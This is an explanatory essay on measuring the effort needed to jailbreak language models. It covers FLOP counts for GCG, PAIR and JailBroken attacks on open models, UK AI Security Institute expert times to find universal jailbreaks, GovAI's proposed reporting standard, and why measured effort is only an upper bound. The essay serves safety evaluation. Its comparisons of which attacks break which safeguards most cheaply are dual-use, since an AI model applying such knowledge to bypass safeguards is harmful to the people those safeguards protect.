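FAR.AI measured an attacker's effort in dollars. Other researchers measure it more directly, in compute or hours of expert work. Both of these measures are versions of the work factor, the classical security term for the effort an attacker needs to break a system.

An attacker who can break a cipher only by guessing its 128-bit key has to try about 1.7 × 10^38 keys on average, which is possible in principle but not in practice. When security engineers calculate this effort, called the work factor, they assume that the attacker knows how the cipher works and lacks only the key, a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. If a mathematician finds a flaw that leaves only a trillion keys to try, the work factor falls sharply even though the cipher hasn't changed.

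### Counting floating-point operations

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who asks two models for a defamatory article. One complies on the first request, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. If the attacker gets ten tries, both models have an attack success rate of 100%.

An attack's compute can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs when it runs a model. Running a text of L tokens (words or parts of words) through a model with N parameters takes about 2 × N × L FLOPs. The total for one attempt includes running the target model, the judge and, for some attacks, another model that writes the prompts. Totals are given in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations.

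A risk-compute curve plots the share of goals broken against the average compute spent per goal, as the number of queries allowed goes up. The attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so easy goals use less compute than hard ones. Two numbers summarise the curve:

- Compute to 50% success is the average compute per goal at the smallest number of queries that breaks at least half of the goals. If the attack never gets that far, the value is infinite.
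- Average efficiency is the amount of success an attacker gets per unit of compute, averaged over the curve. A lower value is better for the defender.

The formula for average efficiency divides the area under the curve by the maximum compute, which gives the curve's average height, a unitless number between 0 and 1. But the published values are per TFLOP, so the actual calculation presumably divides by compute a second time.

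The study compares three attacks on ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 goals from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. The attacks are GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, which picks at random from eight ready-made ways to disguise a request. Each attack got up to ten queries per goal, and the researchers ran every combination with ten random seeds.

The table shows the compute, in TFLOPs, needed to reach 50% success on HarmBench for seven of the models, with the ASR after ten queries in brackets. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. The two Tulu 3 models are versions of the same model, one from early in training, after it has learned from example answers (SFT), and one from the final stage (RLVR).

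| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
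| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

### How much of the cost is the model's size?

Under PAIR, the two smaller Qwen2.5 models have almost the same ASR after ten queries, 99% and 97%, but the 3B model takes more than twice as much compute to reach 50%. A larger model takes more compute to run, so the difference could in principle have nothing to do with its safeguards.

Nearly all of the doubling in compute must come from extra queries, because the larger target adds less than 4% to the compute per query. At the response lengths in the study, one answer takes about 0.25 TFLOPs from the 0.5B model and 1.5 TFLOPs from the 3B model. The judge, which has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens, takes about 32 TFLOPs. A simple count of queries would also have shown that the 3B model resisted for longer.

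GCG runs the target about 130 times per step to test possible changes to the prompt. By the paper's formula, one step takes about 45 TFLOPs on the 0.5B model and 219 on the 7B model, including the judge. Reaching 50% success took twenty times as much compute on the 7B model. About a factor of five comes from each step taking more compute on the larger model, and the remaining factor of four from needing more steps. A 7B model that took the same number of steps to break as the 0.5B model would therefore still look about five times as robust when measured by compute.

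(The published totals are lower than the formula implies, since a single judge call should cost more than the 15.5 TFLOPs reported for PAIR on the smallest model. For the models that broke most easily, the totals are about a quarter of what one query should cost. This looks like a constant factor, which would leave the ratios intact.)

Counting FLOPs is more useful than counting queries for comparing attacks, because a query count gives a GCG step and a ready-made template equal weight. On the Tulu 3 base model, which had no safety training, all three attacks succeeded on every goal within ten queries, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much compute as JailBroken to reach a 50% success rate.

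Models can also rank differently by the compute needed to attack them than by ASR. Under GCG, SafeRL has a lower ASR than Qwen2.5 7B, but reaching 50% ASR on SafeRL takes less than half as much compute. The difference in model size explains a factor of about 1.6 of the 2.1-fold gap in compute.

None of these attacks takes much compute. Running PAIR or JailBroken on all 200 HarmBench goals took between half an hour and an hour on one GPU, and GCG took three to ten hours. These figures are useful for comparing open models of this size, but they give no reason to think that compute alone would deter an attacker.

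### Extra safety training that helped against two attacks

SafeRL and Qwen3-4B are the same size, so the compute needed to attack them can be compared directly. SafeRL took 43% more compute to break than the original Qwen3-4B under PAIR and 16% more under JailBroken. But it was easier to break with GCG, which reached 50% success on SafeRL after 189 TFLOPs and never reached 50% on the original model. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that SafeRL was trained against natural-language attacks, which didn't prepare it for GCG's strange strings of text.

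The average ASR over the three attacks is 73% for the original model and 75% for SafeRL. If the other two attacks had the same weight as each other, SafeRL would look safer only if GCG made up less than about 30% of the corpus.

The work factor avoids this choice of weights, because a sensible attacker would use whichever attack takes the least compute. For both models that is JailBroken, which takes 21.2 TFLOPs against the original and 24.5 against SafeRL. By this measure the extra training helped slightly, and the weakness to GCG matters little to an attacker who only wants to break half of the goals. It could matter more to an attacker whose particular goal resists JailBroken's templates.

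Even under a single attack, which model is easier to break can depend on how much compute the attacker uses. Under PAIR, SafeRL is easier to break than the other model at low compute but harder at high compute.

The compute needed also varies by type of harm. Under JailBroken, reaching 50% success against SafeRL took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime. On JailbreakBench, which has different categories, the highest category took about three times as much as the lowest. Both differences are much larger than the 16% that safety training added overall, so a different mix of goals could easily outweigh the effect of the training.

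The models ranked in almost the same order on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, with rank correlations of at least 0.91 for every measure. This is encouraging, but some of JailbreakBench's goals come from HarmBench. The models also ranged from one with no safety training to ones that resisted most GCG attacks, and differences that large are easy to reproduce.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

FLOPs are hard to count for a closed model, since outsiders don't know its size. They also leave out human skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute instead reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) and a talk by Davies, who works there, give these times:

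| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two companies' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (other misuse) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Two ways of releasing a model | 20 minutes (open weights) | About 5 hours (closed) |

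The first row shows the institute's best-known result, a roughly fortyfold increase in attacker effort over half a year. The experts broke the older model with a publicly known attack that worked on 98% of requests. For the newer model, they had to invent a complex attack, which worked on 89%.

The ten minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing the public attack, while the seven hours include all of the work on the new one. If someone published the new attack, the next tester might also need only ten minutes. The increase is still good evidence of progress, because it suggests that the experts' existing attacks no longer worked on the newer model.

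The institute attributes this progress to investment in safeguards, such as separate models that monitor requests and answers, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In data from a public competition that it ran with Gray Swan, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness. Investment in safeguards also helps explain the third row, since companies have put the most effort into blocking biological requests.

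The published times are hard for an outsider to interpret because the institute doesn't name the models or companies, publish the requests, or give margins of error. One expert might find by luck in an hour what takes another a day. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and adds that the attackers keep getting better as the defences improve. Seven hours of work by today's experts may therefore indicate a stronger defence than seven hours did two years ago.

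OpenAI's description of the institute team that tested its safeguards gives some idea of who the experts are. The team combined experience in attacking AI models with knowledge of biosecurity. Its members could see the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, try unreleased versions of the safeguards and have some protections switched off to study the others. Most attackers have none of these advantages. If the experts had similar access when the institute timed them, an equally skilled outsider would probably take longer. The institute expects a novice to take far longer.

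*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article that Malaysia's The Star carried in May, reports a more recent test in which the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biological misuse, because the type of request alone made a thirtyfold difference in the institute's earlier tests.

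An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it until the developer blocks it, so most of the hours are spent only once. Ehghaghi and colleagues, by contrast, count the compute for each goal. Six hours could be little effort for repeated access to a capable model. The Star also reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network much faster than a skilled hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

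### Proposals for a common standard

Expert times would be easier to compare if everyone measured and reported them in the same way. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from a research organisation that studies AI policy, makes seven recommendations under four principles:

- To make companies comparable, they should test safeguards on shared benchmarks and report the results for each category of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless requests. They should also use a standard format to report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards.
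- They should report on each major way of offering a model separately, because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms.
- They should specify how the safeguards will become stricter as models give more help with biology, and how they will reassess them after new findings.
- They should give vetted scientists access to capabilities that other users can't have, with extra oversight if they relax the model's restrictions.

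The first recommendations would fill some of the gaps in the institute's figures. Reporting how well the model performs after a bypass would also help distinguish jailbreaks that produce expert answers from those that produce useless ones. A shared benchmark would make the results comparable, as a standard population does in health statistics, but it would not show that its mix of requests is the right one.

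GovAI also sketches how to combine the results into "safeguard levels", which would show whether a deployment is adequate against different kinds of attacker. For example, a service might be safe enough against a novice with public jailbreaks but not against a team of experts. The levels would also account for access controls and monitoring after release, which most current tests leave out. The weighting problem could return if strong monitoring made up for a weak model. Setting a minimum for each part would avoid that, although people could still disagree about the minimums.

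### Four changes to the test

Testers can find out how much these measures depend on the corpus by changing something other than the model and seeing how each measure changes.

| Change | ASR | Compute to 50% success | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate some goals | Changes | Changes | Barely changes |
| Give some goals more weight | Changes | Changes | Changes little within a domain, a lot between domains |
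| Raise the budget | Rises or stays the same | Stays the same if already reached | Stays the same if already found |
| Include a new, cheaper attack | Rises or stays the same | Falls | Falls |

Duplicate goals affect the compute measure because it is the average compute spent per goal by the time half of the goals have broken. Suppose four goals break on the first, second, eighth and tenth query, and each query uses 1 TFLOP. The attack reaches 50% after two queries, at an average of 1.75 TFLOPs per goal. If the testers add two copies of the hardest goal, the attack reaches 50% only after eight queries, at an average of 5.8 TFLOPs per goal. The measured effort more than triples, although the model and the attack are the same.

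A universal jailbreak has to work on most of the requests in a domain, so it will usually work on duplicates of them too. Duplicates could change its success rate by a few points, but they would change the time an expert needs to find it only if that rate was close to the minimum the testers accept.

Changing the weights of the goals has a similar effect on compute, up to the fivefold gap between harassment and cybercrime. Expert time is more stable within a domain but varies thirtyfold between biological and other misuse, so a single time for a whole model would depend heavily on the domain. (A latent safety score from item response theory should withstand reweighting if its assumptions hold, but it doesn't measure effort.)

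Once an attack reaches the success threshold, a larger budget doesn't change the measured effort needed to reach it. This is an advantage over the best-of-K ASR, which can keep rising with the budget. But an attack recorded as needing infinite effort may reach the threshold with a larger budget. The GCG runs in this study stopped after ten steps, while the earlier comparison with generation exploitation used 500, so "not reached" is weak evidence that Qwen3-4B resists GCG. Similarly, if the institute's experts had stopped after five hours, they would have recorded the newer model as unbroken. Average efficiency can change with the budget even after the attack has passed 50%, because it covers the whole curve.

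The fourth change affects both measures of effort. An attack that nobody has tried yet could require less effort than the measured amount, regardless of the choice of weights or budget.

### Why measured effort is an upper bound

The effort truly needed to break a model is the cost of the cheapest attack that works, including attacks that nobody has invented. Testers can measure only the attacks they know:

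cost of the cheapest possible attack ≤ cost of the cheapest attack tested

A fixed set of attacks gives only a lower bound on an adaptive attacker's success rate. It also gives only an upper bound on the effort such an attacker needs, because adding an attack to the test can reduce the measured effort but never raise it.

The bound can be loose, as it is for the final version of Tulu 3. A team that had only GCG would have estimated attacker effort at 504 TFLOPs. Adding PAIR would have cut the estimate to 72, and adding JailBroken to 26. That is a drop by a factor of almost 20 without any change to the model, and an attack outside the study could lower the estimate further. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attacks adapted to each defence, which would probably give tighter bounds.

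Estimates of attacker effort in expert hours can also become outdated. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool might replace hours of expert work with computation. The times recorded earlier would still be accurate for the experts who were measured, but they would no longer be good estimates of what an attacker needs.

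Dollar estimates have the same limit, since the prices in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cover only a search through FAR.AI's own techniques.

For most ciphers, too, nobody has proved that no faster attack exists. People trust the best-known ones because experts have publicly tried to break them for decades. Jailbreak research is much younger, and developers keep replacing the models, so when the measured effort to break a model is high, researchers have had far less time to find an easier attack.

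The upper bound also holds only if the attacker has the same knowledge and access as the testers and the recorded successes are real. An outsider who lacks the institute's access, or whose account the developer keeps closing, could need more time than the institute's experts did.

False successes make the measured attacker effort too low. In the compute study, the judge received the attacker's latest prompt but not the original goal, so it couldn't detect when PAIR had drifted from that goal. In one of the paper's examples, the goal was to download pirated files without getting caught, but the answer counted as a success explained how to share open-source software.
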